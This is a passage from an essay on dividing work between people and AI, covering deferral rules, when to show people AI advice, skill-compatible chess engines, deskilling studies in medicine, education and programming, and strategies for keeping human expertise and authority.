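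Current spending may be a poor guide in any case. Trammell shows how even a mild taste for human work could come to dominate the economy. Suppose that a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the amount of machine-made goods she consumes and L the amount of human work. Machines can give her up to ten units of satisfaction and people at most one. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect the value of one more unit of each, spending changes as follows:

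| Machine-made goods (K) | Share of spending on human work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Once she has plenty of machine-made goods, another one adds almost nothing, so she spends her money on concerts instead.

Trammell doubts this will happen, because inventors keep creating new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that people would eventually have enough horses and yurts and spend nearly everything on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and AI could invent new products much faster. Human performances also take time. A concert takes up an evening, and people might refuse even a free ticket if machines offered something far more enjoyable. He concludes that the preference for human work will probably slow the fall in labour's share of income but not reverse it.

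Imas replies that industrialisation replaced craftsmen when most households needed cheap goods, and that people who already have those goods will want something else. He accepts that labour's share of income may fall but expects it to remain substantial, while Trammell thinks it will probably approach zero in the long run. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell answers that the rich of each period, apparently as far back as the Dark Ages, have spent more than the poor on goods valued because a person made them. People have become hundreds of times richer since then, yet performers' share of spending is still close to zero. This is a serious problem for the more optimistic forecasts, although the argument applies better to singers than to nurses, whose work machines have never been able to do.

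Even if demand is strong, the jobs may not go to the people who need them. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* suggests that people would get relational jobs through people they know. Human company also costs money, so if most income goes to the owners of computers, much of this work may consist of serving those owners, and a lonely person with little money may have to make do with a machine.

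## Designing for a division of labour that changes

Hospitals, software companies and public offices have to divide work between people and AI now, without knowing how much or how quickly that division will change. The simplest method is fixed allocation, in which a designer decides once who does what, such as having a radiologist read every scan and a program prepare the bill. Adaptive allocation changes the division during the work, as when a cockpit system takes over routine radio calls from a busy pilot. Learned allocation uses records of past cases to estimate whether a person or the AI would do better on each new case, and assigns it accordingly.

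Fixed allocation makes it clear who is responsible for what, but it goes out of date, as Fitts's list did. Adaptive and learned allocation can stay up to date if somebody keeps measuring what people and machines can do, but people can't always tell in advance which work will be theirs.

### How automation changes the remaining work

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that dividing work by comparing abilities can't make people and automation work well together. MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname for lists like Fitts's. Automation, they say, transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, whereas using such lists means assuming that a machine can take over one part of a job and leave the rest as it was. Their question about people and automation is "How do we make them get along together?" rather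 than who does what.

Suppose a hospital buys a program that marks possible tumours on scans. The program is meant to take over the searching and leave the diagnosis to the radiologist, but she now also has to decide whether to believe each mark, and she may look less carefully at the unmarked parts of the scan. Her error rate from before the program arrived no longer applies, so a division of work based on it may be wrong from the first day.

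*The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that Fitts wanted to use training, design and automation to improve the worker, and argues that this approach sought to make people perform more reliably, like the machines they worked with. Comparing people and machines on reliability favours machines, because it gives little weight to noticing that a task is the wrong one.

The critique is convincing about lists, but work still has to be allocated. A hospital with one radiologist and 1,000 scans has to decide which scans she reads. It can answer much of the critique by measuring how people perform under the new arrangement instead of the old one, and measuring again after each change.

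Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, give two requirements for people and automation to work well together. People need to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and they need to be able to redirect it easily when they think they should step in. Both are useful whether the person or the machine is better at the task. But a person who is much worse than the machine will often redirect it wrongly, so these requirements don't determine how often she should step in.

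### Deferral as a calculation

A deferral rule compares the expected cost of giving a case to the machine with the expected cost of giving it to a person. Let m(x) be the machine's chance of error on case x, h(x) the person's chance of error, L the cost of an error and c the cost of the person's time. The case should go to the person if

L·m(x) > L·h(x) + c,

which is the same as m(x) − h(x) > c/L. It isn't enough for her to be more accurate. She has to be more accurate by a margin that pays for her time.

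In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 scans of four types. An error costs $500 and a doctor's reading costs $10, so the reading is worth paying for only if the doctor's error rate is more than two percentage points lower than the program's.

| Type of scan | Number | Doctor's errors | Old program's errors | Sent to | New program's errors | Sent to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 600 | 3% | 2% | Program | 1% | Program |
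| Faint signs | 250 | 12% | 16% | Doctor | 8% | Program |
| Earlier surgery | 100 | 10% | 25% | Doctor | 11% | Program |
| Poor image | 50 | 20% | 40% | Doctor | 30% | Doctor |

The update cuts the doctor's share of the scans from 40 per cent to 5 per cent. On scans of patients who have had surgery, she still makes one fewer error per hundred than the new program, but avoiding that error saves only $500 and her time costs $1,000.

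A hospital that installed the new program but kept the old rule would pay $32,000 for errors and readings combined. With a new rule, it would pay $24,000 and make nine fewer errors. Leaving every scan to the new program would cost $26,000, so the doctor is still worth involving, but only for 50 scans.

The doctor's error rates need updating too. Her 20 per cent error rate on poor images might have been measured when she read 400 scans a month, whereas she now reads 50. If lack of practice raised it above 28 per cent, the rule would send her nothing. The hospital would also stop learning how well she reads the other types, because only the program reads them. To keep its estimates current, the hospital could send a small random sample of every type to both the doctor and the program.

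The error rates for real cases aren't known, so a program has to estimate m(x) and h(x) from past data. The machine's own confidence can be a poor substitute, as the supervision experiments showed. Amin and colleagues also point out that most methods for learning such rules treat the person's behaviour as fixed. These methods don't allow for her changing how she works because the rule now sends her only hard cases, or because she can see the AI's opinion.

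### When to show people the AI's advice

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a method that accounts for some of these reactions. It needs one curve, V(x), the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing an AI's estimate, x, of the probability that the statement is true. If the AI's estimates are calibrated, the AI alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The best rule leaves a statement to the AI whenever that probability is higher than V(x).

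To estimate the curve, the researchers had 1,501 people each judge 30 statements from Wikipedia. Participants saw GPT-4o's probability for each statement and could search the web. When the AI was completely unsure, participants were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the AI. When it put the probability below 33 or above 69 per cent, they did worse than if they had followed it.

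The researchers then tested five arrangements on 2,000 other people.

| Who decides | What people see | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | AI's probability | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | No advice on the individual statement | 74.7% |
| People always | AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People always | One of three levels of probability | 72.5% |
| People always | No advice on the individual statement | 68.9% |

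GPT-4o alone was right 73.3 per cent of the time, so dividing the statements produced a small but real synergy. Showing people the AI's probability on the statements they received added almost nothing, because the AI was unsure about those statements. Its advice helped much more when people had to decide every statement. Dividing the cases also worked better in the radiology experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar.

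The participants' main mistake was overconfidence. In the first round, 29 per cent of the statements they called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's information would raise it by 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, judged their own ability well but gave the AI too little weight. Training that helps one group might therefore do little for the other.

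Advice can also make people put in less effort. Participants spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure, although this did little harm to their accuracy overall. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, presents a theoretical model in which this kind of effect can justify investing less in the AI's reliability, because people work harder to learn about a decision when they expect to make it. That trade is reasonable when human effort contributes a lot, but its disadvantages grow as AI improves.

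In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues used the same curve to project what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model with web access.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People always decide, with advice | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of statements | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People had to judge about 20 statements for each extra correct answer with GPT-4o, and would have to judge about 35 with Sol. In 2024, having people make every decision with the AI's advice worked slightly better than using the AI alone. An organisation that kept this arrangement after switching to Sol would do more than three points worse than the AI alone.

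These figures are projections, because nobody tested new participants with Sol. People might trust a newer model more, which would change the curve. The researchers also checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the answer key, and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them. Sol's true accuracy is therefore probably higher than 86.4 per cent, and people may have even less to contribute than the table shows.

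### Training an AI for what people miss

Developers usually train an AI to be as accurate as possible on its own, which may not make it the best partner for people. In an interview with MIT IDE, a digital-economy research group, Alex Moehring suggests training AI to focus on information that people are not already using. This would also reduce double-counting, because the AI's advice would repeat less of what the person already knows.

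In a hypothetical example, program A misreads 10 of 100 scans, and a doctor would read two of those correctly. Program B misreads 12, and she would read ten of those correctly. A is more accurate alone, but if the doctor could always tell whether to trust the program's answer or her own, she would read 92 scans correctly with A and 98 with B.

B has an advantage only if she can tell when it is wrong. Otherwise, the hospital has bought a less accurate program and gained nothing. B's advantage also shrinks as the AI's errors become rarer, so a hospital with a very accurate program should give up very little accuracy for a more compatible one. Designing for the pair makes most sense where the person and the AI both still make many mistakes and a reliable rule can separate the AI's mistakes from the person's.

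### Keeping updates compatible with what users expect

People who work with a program for months learn where it tends to fail, but an update can make that knowledge wrong. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) examined this problem. According to Amin and colleagues' summary, an update that makes an AI more accurate can make the team less accurate by increasing overreliance.

Bansal and colleagues measured compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose an old program is right on 80 scans in 100, and a doctor has learned which 80. She accepts its answers on those and reads the other 20 herself, getting 15 right, for a total of 95. A new version is right on 90 scans: 72 of the original 80 and 18 of the other 20. Its compatibility is 72/80, or 90 per cent. If she keeps her old habits, she accepts eight new errors and ignores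 the program's answers on the 20 scans where it has improved. The total falls to 87, even though the program alone gets ten more scans right than before.

Their remedy was to penalise a new version during training for errors on cases that the old version got right. This usually makes the new version somewhat less accurate, and it is more suitable for a hospital that trains its own software than for one that rents a general model from a large developer. A hospital that rents can still run both versions on its past cases, list the kinds of case where the new one does worse, and tell its staff before switching. If the new version is much better on every kind of case, teaching people to stop overruling it matters more than keeping it compatible with the old one.

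### Chess engines for weaker partners

Chess is a clean way to test whether the strongest machine is also the best partner. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) paired strong engines with Maia, a weaker engine that imitates human players, mostly those at about the 20th percentile on the website Lichess. In one variant of the game, a coin toss before each move decided which partner played it, and the two could not consult. In the other, the strong partner chose the type of piece to move, such as a knight, and the weak partner chose the move.

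They built three kinds of partner. The first searched ahead using only Maia's predictions. The second calculated which move would work best over the next two turns, given who might play them. The third learned by playing many games in such teams. Each partner then teamed up with a weak player against Leela, a superhuman engine, and an identical weak player.

All three beat Leela's team in both games. The short-range calculator scored about 66 per cent of the points in the coin-toss game, and the engine that searched with Maia's predictions scored 60 per cent in the other game. But in ordinary chess against Leela, the short-range calculator scored 14 per cent and the engine based on Maia scored 0.5 per cent.

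The researchers measured how much each move reduced a side's chance of winning. In the coin-toss games, the short-range calculator's own moves lowered that chance by 1.37 percentage points on average, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But its weak partner's moves lowered it by 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. The calculator played slightly worse moves than Leela, but they left its partner in positions the partner could handle.

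Some of the new engines' advantage came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team, rather than from helping their partners. In the game with piece types, the best engine made its own partner's moves slightly worse. Most workplaces have no weak opponent to trap, so the scores overstate what a considerate AI would add there.

The results also depended on knowing the partner. When the short-range calculator was paired with models of 23 individual players it had not been designed for, it scored a median of 53.3 per cent against Leela's team and clearly won with 18 of them. Engines built for Maia lost when their partner was a conventional engine as strong as Maia but with a very different style. Hamade and colleagues did not test the engines with people.

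The strong engine, Leela, needed to accommodate its partner only because the rules gave the partner half the moves. It would have done better playing every move itself. Skill-compatible design therefore doesn't provide a reason to involve a person, but it is useful where a person has to take over, for example when a self-driving car hands control to its driver or a nurse continues a treatment that a program began.

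### What happens to people's skills

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operators instead of eliminating them. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and deal with emergencies. But operators who seldom control the process by hand get worse at it, and they need the most skill in an emergency. The more reliable the automation, the less practice they get, so the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training. Bainbridge suggested regular periods of manual control or practice on simulators.

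*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this problem at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out polyps during colonoscopy. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. The 19 doctors were experienced, so the fall wasn't due to beginners failing to learn.

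The study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. It also doesn't show whether doctors lost ability or made less effort. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, notes that the two need different remedies. A doctor who can still find adenomas but has stopped looking hard may respond to more responsibility or better incentives, while one who has lost the ability needs practice. Testing doctors under standard conditions, with good reasons to try hard, would help distinguish lost ability from reduced effort.

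Randomised trials give stronger evidence about learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school pupils mathematics practice with a standard GPT-4 chatbot, with a tutoring version that gave hints, or with no AI. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but pupils who had used it scored 17 per cent lower than the group without AI in a later exam that everyone took without AI. The tutoring version raised practice scores by 127 per cent and largely avoided the drop in exam scores. Both versions used the same model, so the different results came from the design of the assistance.

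In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group finished only slightly sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, and averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. Participants who asked the AI to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write the code, though they chose how to use it. Both trials tested people soon afterwards, so neither shows how much those who used AI would have caught up later.

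An organisation can lose skill even if none of its staff do. Rohde (2026) argues in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* that companies which hire fewer beginners because AI does the routine work also train fewer future experts. Output may hold up for years while the company loses its ability to recover from unusual failures. The argument is conceptual, without new data, and assumes that the company will still need experts when its current ones retire. If AI can handle the unusual failures by then, having fewer apprentices won't reduce output.

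### When help today changes what works tomorrow

Heydari combines these concerns, arguing that assistance changes people's skills and habits, and so changes which arrangement will work best later. People take longer to recover a lost skill than a designer takes to switch off an AI suggestion. The arrangement that gives the best results this month may therefore be a bad choice for the year.

The usual measure of AI's benefit, the gap between people's scores with and without it, can hide a decline in both scores. Suppose people score 90 with AI and 80 without it, and a year later they score 85 with it and 70 without it. The benefit appears to have grown from 10 points to 15, although both scores have fallen. An organisation should therefore track the scores as well as the gap between them.

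Heydari illustrates adaptive allocation with a simulated workflow in which a case succeeds only if three AI components all get their part right. Human specialists can review one part of one case in each of 30 periods. A review may correct an error, improve the specialist's skill, and provide feedback that improves the AI. Rotating reviews among the three parts in a fixed order produced 26.6 successful cases after costs, with later cases counting slightly less. The best possible schedule set in advance produced almost the same number. Choosing each review based on how much people and AI had actually improved produced 29.2.

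Under a simple rule, people review the part with the least accurate AI, and ties go to the specialist who is best at catching errors. This rule did practically as well as the optimal policy, and staff could follow it without running the simulation. The gain almost disappeared when the AI could not learn from corrections, so the rule helps mainly by directing human effort to where it improves the AI.

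The model doesn't include forgetting, so it can't show how to preserve people's skills. Once every AI component has reached its highest level, further review is no longer worthwhile and people stop reviewing. The best plan for the organisation is to use human expertise to make that expertise unnecessary. Whether this is also a good plan for the specialists depends on what happens to their jobs, which the model leaves out.

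### Three strategies

An organisation that expects the division of labour between people and AI to keep changing can measure how well each performs now, divide the work accordingly, and repeat this after each important update to the AI. It then doesn't have to choose between forecasts of AI progress that differ by half a century. This approach is reasonable when results arrive quickly, mistakes are reversible and people can relearn a task fairly easily. Fact-checking and routine programming come fairly close to meeting these conditions.

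The objection is that a series of sensible revisions can lead to a result nobody would have chosen. Each update moves a little more work to the AI, so people get less practice and do worse when their performance is next measured. Developers also replace a model within months, while a radiologist trains for years, so an organisation can't adjust its supply of experts as quickly as its software.

A second strategy is to preserve human skill and accept some loss of output. This makes most sense when the AI might fail or become unavailable, people could take over in time, and the skill would be slow to rebuild. The loss can be considerable. Suppose a program misreads 5 per cent of a hospital's 100,000 scans a year, doctors who read scans regularly misread 10 per cent, and doctors who are out of practice misread 16 per cent. If doctors read 5,000 scans a year without the program to stay in practice,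 they make 250 more errors than the program would. In a week without the program, they would make about 115 fewer errors than doctors who were out of practice. The program would therefore have to be unavailable for more than two weeks a year before the policy reduced total errors.

But the hospital could keep those errors from reaching patients by having doctors read the 5,000 scans first and letting the program make the final decision. At two minutes each, this would take 167 hours a year, and a single week-long failure could make that time worthwhile. Many objections to preserving skill are really objections to practising on live cases without a check.

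A stronger objection is that the skill may not be worth preserving. If the AI becomes so much better than people that they could take over only the easiest cases in an emergency, a second, independently developed AI may be a better backup, though the organisation would have to guard against both systems failing for the same reason. Preserving the skill for its own sake, or because people enjoy using it, is a separate choice, and an employer facing competition is unlikely to keep paying for it.

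The third strategy is to plan for full automation of the task while people keep authority over its goals. A hospital, for example, would let programs read every scan, while doctors, patients and managers would decide how many false alarms to accept for each extra cancer found. This is reasonable when trials show that the AI does better alone than with human help, including on rare cases. Someone independent must also be able to check outcomes, and people must be able to state the goals clearly enough to notice if the system misses them.

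Planning too early for AI to outperform people can do harm. A country that had stopped training radiologists in 2016 would now have a severe shortage. It couldn't quickly replace five years of missing graduates, whereas a hospital that tests automation on one type of scan can go back to its old process. Stopping training therefore requires much stronger evidence than automating a task.

People's authority over goals can also become a formality. If they no longer understand the work, they may not know which trade-offs exist, and they may depend on the AI to tell them whether it has met their goals. To keep real authority, an organisation would need people who understand the consequences of each choice, outcome data that the AI doesn't control, and a practical way to stop or replace the system. It would have to keep paying for some human expertise after people had stopped doing the task. That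 expertise would be different from a radiologist's skill at reading scans, and nobody yet knows whether people can acquire it without first having done the work.
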